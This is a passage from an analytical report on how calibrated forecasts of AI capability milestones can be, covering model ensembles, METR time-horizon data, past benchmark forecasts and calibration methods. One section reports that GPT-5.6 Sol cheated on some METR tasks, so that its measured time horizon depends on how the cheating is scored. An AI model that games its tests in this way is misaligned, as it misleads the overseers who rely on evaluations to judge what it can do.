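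Combining several language models helps more, if they really differ. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. The best combination of five runs, with at most three from any one model, used two from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate by itself, but removing it lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other.

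Aitchison and colleagues selected the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, and they give no confidence intervals, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. They treat only the ranking of contributions as robust.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) directly measured an average pairwise correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions. By the effective-number formula, three such forecasts would carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

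This correlation doesn't show that the models reason alike. A model's error on a question is its stated probability minus the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Because the outcome is the same for every model, errors can be correlated even when forecasts are unrelated. Suppose 35% of events happen, and two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance is 0.2275 for the outcomes and 0.04 for each forecaster's probabilities, so the error correlation is 0.2275/0.2675 ≈ 0.85. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, although Spiro found a similar correlation after removing the questions where this seemed likely.

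A forecaster can ask a language model for an interval instead of using the spread of repeated runs. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The questions came from news articles dated September 2025 to January 2026, and the models could search older articles.

| Model | Answers inside its 90% intervals |
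|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 (lowest) | 61.5% |

None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. If the errors were normal and unbiased, Gemini's intervals would have had to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach it, and DeepSeek's about 1.9 times. The models tended to give wider intervals when their estimates were less accurate, so the widths were somewhat informative. But coverage fell for large numbers, and was below 65% for most models when the answer was above 100,000.

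*QuantSightBench* tests the uncertainty that a model states, which may differ a lot from the spread of its repeated answers. Its questions also concern events a few months ahead, so we don't know whether intervals for AI milestones would be too narrow by the same amount. Still, all 11 models gave intervals that were too narrow, so averaging them probably wouldn't correct the problem.

### The same measurements in different forecasts

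The two AI 2027 models and the time-horizon anchor of the AI Futures Model all use METR's measurements. People on forecasting panels can also read these measurements and the forecasts based on them. An error in the measurements could therefore affect forecasts that seem to use quite different methods.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined how much public evidence on AI progress comes from the same sources. He collected records for 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of the 71 quantitative results he collected, mostly benchmark scores, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme.

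Costa measured concentration by squaring each source's share of the results and adding the squares. The total is 0.542, of which METR's share contributes 0.536. The reciprocal of the total is 1.85, so the collection is as concentrated as if 1.85 sources had supplied equal shares, although it includes results from 16 sources.

This number resembles the effective number of models, but it depends only on how many results each source supplied, not on whether those results are wrong. The concentration would do no harm if METR's measurements were perfect, and two organisations that used the same flawed tasks would count as two sources despite sharing an error. We therefore can't convert 1.85 into an error correlation or use it to widen a forecast.

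The percentages also depend on which systems Costa, the sole author, selected. He chose them partly for an analysis of computing power and capability, and he warns that they are not a complete list of releases. A different selection might give METR a smaller share.

Only seven of the 62 systems in his records have both a public estimate of training compute and a METR 50% time horizon. Training compute is missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, whose developers don't release the model itself, and none of the 35 open-weight systems has a METR time horizon. The gaps follow the developers' disclosure practices, so the seven complete cases are unlikely to be a random sample.

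Someone who wanted to forecast time horizon from training compute alone would have to fit a line to those seven systems. Even if the relationship is straight on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, the forecast becomes much less certain outside the data. For seven evenly spaced points with scatter s around the line, the standard deviation of a forecast as far beyond the last point as the whole record is long is

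s√(1 + 1/7 + 81/28) ≈ 2.0s.

Because we must estimate both the line and s from seven points, a 90% interval extends about 4.0s on either side of the forecast. If we knew the line and the scatter exactly, it would extend only 1.6s.

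## How AI capability forecasts have compared with outcomes

Comparing a median forecast with the outcome shows whether the forecast was too high or too low, but not whether the forecaster was overconfident or underconfident. To test calibration, we need a full distribution, an interval, or a probability for a yes-or-no event. People who forecast AI capabilities have sometimes given these, but often only a median.

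### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters gave full probability distributions for the best score of any AI system on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results.

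| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were in the far upper tails of the forecast distributions, while the other two were less extreme. If we count a result outside the 90% interval as a miss, four independent, calibrated forecasts would produce two or more misses about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both test language models, and if those two forecasts always missed together, the probability would be 11%.

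Hypermind's software may have contributed to the MMLU miss by limiting how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, guessed a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have contained the result without this limit. The limit doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had paid the Samotsvety team for a forecast with no such limit, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's distribution for 2026.

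The forecast of 12.7% for MATH was too low because a model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. Its developers published the result on the day the question closed. If they had published it a day later, the outcome would have been about 7% and the forecast would have been too high.

The next round of forecasts went better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. If a forecaster is calibrated, two independent outcomes will both fall between the 34th and 66th percentiles about 10% of the time, so these results are consistent with good calibration but also with distributions that were too wide. Hypermind's forecasters had a month more information than Steinhardt. The MATH result fell within their range, but the MMLU result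 was again far outside their range.

Steinhardt also examined forecasts for 2024 from a tournament of superforecasters and AI experts. He had no outcomes yet, so he compared them with the Metaculus forecast of August 2023. It gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%. All four should have been near 5%. This suggests that the tournament forecasters were overconfident or that their forecasts were too low, but the comparison is only with a later forecast.

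In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on the forecasting platform Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). Prieto also describes an earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found only weak and inconclusive evidence of bias.

### An extrapolation tested on past data

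Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of extrapolating benchmark scores. Two of them fit an S-shaped curve directly to release dates or to the computing power used in training. The other four first forecast a general measure of capability, z, and then convert it into a score:

z = c · input + d,

score = σ(ez + f), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The input is again the release date or the logarithm of training compute. One choice for z is a model's Elo rating, which comes from users' votes between pairs of answers on the website Chatbot Arena. The other, called PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the differences between models.

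The researchers sorted 38 language models by release date and divided them into four groups of roughly equal size. They used each method to predict the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. They did this for six benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, reasoning and following instructions.

The first experiment tested only the conversion from a capability measure to a score. On a scale where a perfect score is 1, the root mean square error was 0.068 for PC-1, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for training compute and 0.146 for release date alone, more than twice the error for PC-1. But PC-1 is calculated from the new model's results on other benchmarks, so it isn't available before the model exists.

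The second experiment tested the whole path from the input to the score, using only the leading models.

| Path to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

When the forecaster knew only the date, forecasting through PC-1 reduced the error by about a third. Each test period contained few leading models, and some were only two months long, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts made years ahead. The forecasts were also single values, so the experiment did not test calibration.

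### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three benchmarks for January 2026. They used Elo ratings, rather than PC-1, as the intermediate step because nearly all the leading models have one, while many lack some of the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. At about the same time, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the best scores at the end of 2025, and 421 did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the results.

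| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | AI Digest median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, experts score 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | not forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | not forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

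The two forecasts differed by only 1 percentage point for SWE-bench Verified and 4 points for Cybench. But they missed in the same direction on each benchmark, by 6 to 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16 to 20 points on Cybench. A forecaster who used the gap between the two forecasts to estimate uncertainty would have been badly overconfident.

The RE-Bench figures are the least comparable. Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated from tests in which METR had made little effort to get the best performance from each model, and the final score came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. For the other two benchmarks, the table shows the forecasts for models with the best available tools and prompts. Pimpale and colleagues expected models with a simple setup to score only 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench.

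We can also express the errors of Pimpale and colleagues in months, which is more useful for judging a crossing date. On their curve, log(s/(1 − s)) rises steadily over time, where s is the score. For Cybench it is 0.66 in January 2026, when s is 66%, and 2.20 in December 2026, when they expected 90%. That is a rise of about 0.14 a month. The actual score of 82% gives 1.52, which their curve reaches about six months after January. Progress on Cybench was therefore about six months ahead of the forecast. The same calculation puts SWE-bench Verified about three months behind the forecast and RE-Bench about 17 months ahead. (These are rough figures, because the later dates are medians from resampled data and may not lie exactly on the fitted curve.)

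Pimpale and colleagues gave 95% intervals for the dates on which systems would reach certain scores. For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, their best guess was December 2026 and the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A system had reached that score by the end of 2025, a year before the best guess but inside the interval if it happened after July. The interval was almost eight years wide, so one success is weak evidence of calibration. Their intervals for reaching 90% were October 2025 to September 2027 for SWE-bench Verified and April 2026 to April 2029 for Cybench. The record scores on both benchmarks were still below 90% at the end of 2025.

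The AI Digest survey also included four yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for autonomy, and all three ratings rose. The fourth question was about persuasion, a category OpenAI abolished, so it can't be scored. The Brier score for the other three is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on each would have scored. But if the three probabilities were correct and the events independent, all three would happen 12% of the time, so this isn't good evidence of miscalibration.

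### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, published her forecasts for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. Within two months, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

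Cotra also described ten tasks, and gave AI systems about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing each of the five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports how these forecasts stood on 13 August.

| Stated chance | Done | Probably done, unclear or disputed | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | finishing a Pokémon game, solving the hardest problem in the 2026 mathematical olympiad | making a simple visual novel, organising a child's party | making a four-minute film |
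| 20% | none | writing a publishable mathematics paper | winning at a complex card game, organising a wedding, making a festival-quality film, making a high-quality game |

On a strict count, AI systems had done two of the five easier tasks and none of the harder ones. On a generous count, they had done four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, which is what calibrated probabilities of 80% and 20% would produce on average. How the doubtful cases are judged can therefore change the result as much as a serious calibration error would. An early count is also incomplete, because a task can be recorded as done at any time but as failed only when the year ends. Cotra judged that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

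Several other forecasts have only a median. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels gave medians of 3 to 3.5 hours for the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, and one system had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May. These were probably too low, but we can't tell from medians alone whether the panels' distributions were too narrow.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar error for time horizons on tasks that a model must do without writing out its reasoning. The researchers' earlier median forecast was that this horizon would exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. They can't measure it more precisely because the model does so well on their tasks. Even the low end of the range is above the 7-minute threshold,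 but Astra may or may not have passed 30 minutes.

At least one forecast was too fast. AI Futures Project graded its *AI 2027* scenario in February 2026 and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, according to a reader's comment on the project's blog. At that pace, developments that take a year in the scenario would take about 18 months. This grade isn't a test of Lifland's probabilities, because the scenario describes a single course of events and his overall median for the superhuman coder was three years later than the scenario's date.

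Some forecasts with a stated interval can't be checked for years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and extrapolated the trend to a 50% time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure even a 2.6-week horizon.

### How many separate tests there have been

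The 2022 and 2023 forecasts gave full distributions for six outcomes that can be used to test calibration. The 2025 forecasts add three yes-or-no outcomes and one interval. If outcomes from the same year had a correlation of 0.3, the earlier formula for clusters implies that these ten outcomes would carry as much information as about six independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, they would carry as much as about four.

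The correlation could well be high, because one advance can affect many questions. Minerva's result alone made the forecasts of Hypermind, Lifland and Samotsvety look too low. Its score of 50.3% was also close to 55%, the 95th percentile of the tournament superforecasters' initial forecast for 2024. The forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues and of the AI Digest respondents share outcomes on three benchmarks, so counting both sets doesn't double the evidence.

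Of the several forecasters covered by the ten outcomes, Hypermind's crowd has the longest record, and three of its six outcomes fell outside its 90% intervals. Independent, calibrated forecasts would miss at least that often only about 2% of the time. All three outcomes were above the intervals, which suggests that the distributions were centred too low, but the distributions may also have been too narrow.

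How a forecaster adjusts to a surprising result affects her next forecast. Suppose a result is two standard deviations above her mean, and she must then give the probability of exceeding that level on a similar occasion. She will say 50% if she moves her mean up to the result, but 16% if she keeps her mean and doubles her standard deviation.

The Metaculus questions form a larger sample, but they cover many kinds of event and ended at different times, so we can't simply add their 69 outcomes to the count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, concludes that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed for calibration.

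### One system with three time horizons

The outcome itself may be in dispute. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Its estimated 50% time horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
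| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative.

Suppose the question was whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have a time horizon of at least 24 hours. The answer is no under the standard method and yes under either of the others. A forecaster who said 80% would have a Brier score of 0.64 if the answer is no and 0.04 if it is yes. As the final result for Cotra's forecast, 11.3 hours would be below her 20th percentile and 71 hours would be above her 80th. The same test results could therefore suggest that her forecast was too high or too low, depending on the method.

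The intervals don't settle the question either. We can get a rough probability from each by treating the logarithm of the time horizon as normally distributed, with a separate standard deviation on each side of the estimate. Under the standard method, the distance from 11.3 to 40 hours implies a standard deviation of (ln 40 − ln 11.3)/1.96 ≈ 0.64 above the estimate. The 24-hour threshold is ln 24 − ln 11.3 ≈ 0.75 above the estimate, or about 1.17 standard deviations, which gives a 12% chance that the true value exceeds it. If we discard the cheating attempts, the same calculation with the lower half of that method's interval gives 89%.

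Anyone who doesn't know which rule will apply has to forecast that as well. With a 70% chance of the standard method and a 30% chance that METR discards the attempts, the probability is

0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 35%.

Much of the uncertainty in this 35% is about METR's decision rather than what the system can do. A question can avoid this by stating in advance how to score cheating and whether the central estimate or the whole interval must be above the threshold.

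### When the test changes

A new version of a test can also change the forecast date for crossing a threshold. Under Time Horizon 1.0, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lowered the estimate to 131 days. A rise from 20 to 80 hours, which is two doublings, would take 262 days at the new rate instead of 330, about ten weeks less.

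No single conversion factor links the two versions. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, for example, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by only 11%. Costa fitted a line to seven systems that METR had measured with both versions:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β log₂(old horizon).

If the slope β were 1, METR could convert every old estimate by multiplying it by the same number. Costa found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old scale is an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. That alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137 days, close to METR's new figure.

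Suppose the two versions agree at 3 hours. A system with a 17-hour horizon under the old version would then have a horizon of about 24 hours under the new one, and would cross the threshold only under the new version. A system at 24 hours under the old version would be at about 37 hours under the new one, with a range of 25 to 54 hours based on Costa's interval for the slope. He estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems measured with both versions.

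The switch to Time Horizon 1.1 also affected forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists it, along with results from new systems, among the reasons for moving Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A forecaster who fits a trend to one version and scores the forecast with another may mistake a change of scale for a forecasting error.

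Other benchmarks have had similar problems. The 2023 MATH question excluded systems trained on certain data. One excluded system scored about 10 points higher than the official result of 69.6%, and counting it would have put the outcome at a higher percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified contain errors. If systems can't solve those problems, the highest possible score is 90% to 95%, so a forecast of when systems will reach 90% depends partly on whether anybody fixes the test.

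Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Forecasters may then cancel questions about those benchmarks. If they cancel the questions where progress was fastest, the remaining ones will make past forecasts look less pessimistic about progress than they were.

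## Whether spread can be calibrated for AI milestones

A sceptic can argue against calibrated milestone probabilities in four steps:

1. Every tested method of turning disagreement into a probability takes its calibration from many past forecasts and their outcomes.
2. AI milestones offer few such outcomes, the outcomes depend on one another, and the conditions behind them keep changing.
3. The spread of the forecasts can't replace the missing outcomes, because it doesn't show the errors that the forecasts share.
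4. Therefore nobody can have a calibrated probability that an AI milestone will arrive by a given date.

### Three models and four answers

Suppose three models give median arrival dates of 2029.5 (mid-2029), 2031.5 and 2034.5 for some milestone. The mean is about 2031.8 and the standard deviation is about 2.5 years.

| Method | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
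| Counting | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Plug-in normal | 13% | 37% | 90% |
| t distribution | 22% | 40% | 81% |
| Normal, error correlation 0.8 | 29% | 44% | 73% |

The last row assumes that the three models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, which makes the typical error of their mean 2.1 times the spread. (A t distribution of that width would give 32%, 44% and 70%.)

The four methods differ by 11 percentage points for the end of 2030, but by 29 points for the end of 2028. The end of 2030 is close to the mean, where widening the curve changes the probability very little. The end of 2028 is in the lower tail, so its probability depends mostly on the assumed width. Late dates are sensitive for the same reason, but early ones usually matter more because they leave less time to prepare. A government that would start preparing at a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 would do so only if it used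 one of the methods in the last two rows.

These calculations use only the medians. If each model also gave a normal distribution around its median with a standard deviation of 4 years, averaging the three distributions would give 27% by the end of 2028 and 43% by the end of 2030. This makes better use of the models, but the choice of 4 years would still need to be justified.

### How far the premises hold

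A forecaster can state a probability without any past outcomes by assuming that the real arrival date is exchangeable with the three models' dates. If the dates are also normally distributed, the t distribution gives a calibrated 22% probability of arrival by the end of 2028. But three dates are too few to tell whether those assumptions are true. The sceptic's conclusion is therefore too strong, because the forecaster's probability might be calibrated even though she couldn't demonstrate it. For someone deciding how far to rely on that probability, being unable to demonstrate calibration is nearly as bad as lacking it.

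Few AI outcomes are available for calibrating spread. The ten scored outcomes in the previous section carry as much information as four to six independent ones, and none is the arrival of general AI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions.

Collecting data on many technologies doesn't always solve this. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) examined 204 capabilities and tried to predict which would advance in a given year. Its test samples contained four advances in 80 cases for 2009 and eleven in 175 for 2016. Adding twenty indicators drawn from the products on the market made the predictions worse. For 2016, the chance of ranking an advancing capability above a non-advancing one fell from 62% to 50%, no better than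 guessing.

The premise about shared error is the hardest to dispute, because shared error cancels when we subtract one forecast from another. Forecasts of technology costs show that shared error can matter in practice. Under the general form of Moore's law, a cost falls by a constant percentage each year, while under Wright's law it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from the two laws and found that in the vast majority of cases their errors had the same sign and a similar size, so the small gap between two such forecasts would have been a poor guide to how wrong both were.

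Experts can share errors too. Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out in *How predictable is technological progress?* that, for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

### Pooling forecasts of lower thresholds

A forecaster with no outcomes for a milestone may have outcomes for lower thresholds on the same scale. For example, the best AI time horizon has passed 1 hour, 2 hours and 4 hours. The forecaster can predict the date of each crossing using only earlier data, then use the errors to set the width of the milestone forecast.

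This works if forecast errors at the same lead time are as large for high thresholds as for low ones. Even then, there are fewer independent errors than crossings, because one burst of progress brings several crossings forward together. The record from 2019 to October 2026 contains fifteen non-overlapping six-month periods but only one five-year period. It therefore provides some evidence about errors a few months ahead, but very little about errors for a milestone expected in 2031.

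Hindsight also makes the errors look smaller. A modeller working in 2026 already knows that time horizons grew roughly exponentially, and will probably choose a model that fits that growth. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026) separates errors on the data used to fit a model from errors on later data. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which intervals based on the fitted data were too narrow.

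Thresholds from different tests are even harder to pool. Costa compared the scores of six systems on the MMLU exam benchmark and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, by fitting a line from the old scores to the new ones. The slope was 0.98 on a log-odds scale, 1.31 for plain percentages and 1.98 for logarithms of the scores. A slope of 1 means that differences between systems carry over unchanged, so whether the differences stay about the same or roughly double depends on the scale.

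The level a milestone requires may also be unknown. Lifland's and Jurkovic's central estimates of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need were 6.3 doublings apart, or about 28 months of progress at 4.5 months per doubling. Past crossings can show how well someone extrapolates a trend, but not which level corresponds to the milestone.

Suppose the modellers did have five independent past errors for the mean of the three models, with a typical size of 2.1 times the spread. The earlier chi-squared calculation would give a 90% interval of 1.4 to 4.4 for the true factor. Across that interval, the probability of arrival would range from 21% to 40% by the end of 2028, and from 41% to 47% by the end of 2030.

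### Testing the models on one another

A perfect-model test would treat each timeline model's arrival date in turn as the true one and use the other models to forecast it. If the models supply only single dates, the test adds no information beyond their spread. In the example, the mean of the other two models misses by 3.5, 0.5 and 4 years, a root mean square error of 3.1 years. With m models, this error is always √(m/(m − 1)) times the standard deviation of the dates, so it can be calculated without running the test.

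In a fuller and more useful version, the modellers could use one model to simulate AI progress from 2019 until the milestone arrives, then give the other models only the part before October 2026, as if it were real data. This would show, for example, whether extrapolating time horizons would recover the right date in a simulated world where the speed-up of software engineers determines it. It might also reveal programming mistakes like the one in Lifland and Jurkovic's model.

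The result applies to the real milestone only if reality differs from the models no more than they differ from one another. That is hard to defend for models that use the same METR measurements and make similar assumptions about computing power.

### Borrowing error sizes from other technologies

Farmer and Lafond offer the best-tested substitute for missing outcomes. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each, they repeatedly fitted a trend to the five most recent yearly changes and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 hindcasts in total.

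Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks accumulate, so after τ years they contribute a variance of τK². The forecaster must also estimate the constant amount from m past changes, which has an error variance of K²/m. That error repeats every year, so it contributes τ²K²/m. The total error variance is

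K²(τ + τ²/m).

K is itself an estimate, so each error divided by its estimated typical size should follow a t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The division lets the researchers put fast and slow technologies, and short and long forecasts, on a single scale.

The observed squared errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by letting each year's shock partly carry over into the next. They needed a carry-over parameter of 0.63 to match the errors, although a weighted average of direct estimates from the technologies was only 0.25. They therefore set the width partly from thousands of forecast errors, which AI forecasters don't have.

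The 6,391 errors aren't independent, because the forecasts overlap and long records contribute many more errors than short ones. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by simulating the whole collection of forecasts many times. With the parameter at 0.63, the model passed their test of the error distribution.

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) tested probabilistic forecasts of wind-turbine costs against later data. The forecasts tended to be too high, but the difference from perfect calibration was not statistically significant. This gives some further support but doesn't prove the forecasts were calibrated, since a small test can easily miss real miscalibration.

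To apply these errors to AI, we must assume that AI progress behaves like the other technologies, with its own rate and its own K. Faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, so we can estimate K from the rate. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year in natural logarithms, which is outside the range of the data, where the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.84 a year. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves relating shocks to rates, and at the AI rate they give quite different values of K, 0.92 and 0.57.

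Suppose the milestone in the example is a known time horizon, and the trend reaches it at the three models' mean date of 2031.8. A forecaster in October 2026 has seven yearly changes to work with. At the end of 2028, the trend would still be 4.9 doublings short. With K at 0.92 and the carry-over included, the standard deviation of the error is 2.8 doublings, and the t distribution gives a 7% chance of having reached the milestone. With K at 0.57, the chance is 2%. By the end of 2030, the chances rise to 38% and 31%, respectively.

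These probabilities are lower than most of those in the example's table because they cover only departures from the trend, not uncertainty about the level the milestone requires or whether the test measures real work. The choice of technologies may also make the errors too small. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, which a forecaster at the time could not always have known. They report that their basic results don't depend much on which data they include, but we can't learn how often a capability trend stalls from cost records, however they are selected.

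### Widening by a published factor

A forecaster could simply choose a factor for the shared error, multiply the spread by it and publish both numbers. In the example, the probability by the end of 2028 is then

Φ(−1.13/f),

where f is the factor. With no widening the probability is 13%. A factor of 1.7, roughly what the IPCC's judgement implied for climate models, gives 25%, and a factor of 3 gives 35%. By the end of 2030, the same factors give 37%, 42% and 46%.

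Readers can replace the factor with their own, as they can with an assumed correlation. The probability is calibrated only if the forecaster's estimate of the models' shared error is roughly right, and experience with a different kind of model may be a poor guide to that error.

Forecasters can also widen a distribution too much. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) examined the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, which are full distributions that include the Bank's judgement. Three quarters ahead, only 30% of them were sharper than the long-run distribution of inflation. Researchers could discover this because new inflation figures keep coming out. Someone forecasting a single AI milestone might never learn that her widening factor was too large.

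The factor f can't correct an error in the centre either. However large f is, the probability for any date before 2031.8 stays below 50%. If all three models are two years too late, correcting the centre would raise the plug-in normal's probability by the end of 2028 from 13% to 37%. Widening the curve around the wrong centre only partly makes up for this error.

### Months ahead and years ahead

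The sceptical argument is much weaker for milestones a few months away. Every quarter, a forecaster can ask whether several benchmark scores will pass certain thresholds, see the answers soon afterwards and adjust. With ten questions a quarter and a correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes, the earlier formula implies that a forecaster would need about 16 quarters, or four years, to detect reasonably reliably that events given a 70% chance really have a 50% chance. That is slow, given that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, but possible. A forecaster could also detect larger errors sooner.

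Sixteen non-overlapping five-year forecasts would take 80 years. Overlapping forecasts would provide some information sooner, but little about whether the typical error in a five-year forecast is 3 years or 6.

Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who is well calibrated on precise, short-term questions may be poorly calibrated on vague, long-term ones. Extending calibration from short-term to long-term questions requires an assumption about how errors grow over time. Under Farmer and Lafond's random walk with seven past changes, and ignoring the carry-over, a typical five-year error is about 2.7 times the one-year error. A forecaster could use that ratio for a threshold on a stable benchmark. It would be less suitable for a one-off event, such as a company replacing its entire coding staff, because benchmark errors don't show which score that event requires.

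### Small training runs, where repetition is cheap

Some AI capabilities provide repeated outcomes, because researchers can train the same small model many times. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used such repeated runs to forecast when a capability would appear during training, and calculated the forecast intervals with conformal prediction.

Conformal prediction builds an interval from past errors without assuming a normal curve. The forecaster makes a point forecast for each of n past cases and sorts the sizes of the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, she takes the error in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, and adds and subtracts it from the new forecast. With 15 past cases, the position is 14.4, rounded up to 15, so she uses the largest error. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any of the 16 ranks,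 so the interval has a 15/16, or about 94%, chance of containing the outcome.

By the same argument, even an interval based on the largest of n past errors guarantees coverage of only n/(n + 1). Three past errors support at most a 75% interval, and a 90% interval requires at least nine.

Howe trained 30 small language models with identical settings, changing only the random seed. Each model learned to continue a repeated passage by copying what had followed it earlier, an ability called induction. In each run the ability appeared suddenly, somewhere between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. A part of the model that attends to the preceding word or symbol formed first, and Howe used its formation as an alarm. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the training run.

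The interval's width, 300 steps, was based on 15 runs, and the interval contained the actual time in all 15 remaining runs. Howe then tested the rule, which was fixed in advance, on two new setups. It was right in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the training data, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. If the real coverage were only 80%, the chance of at least 34 successes in 35 independent runs would be about 0.4%.

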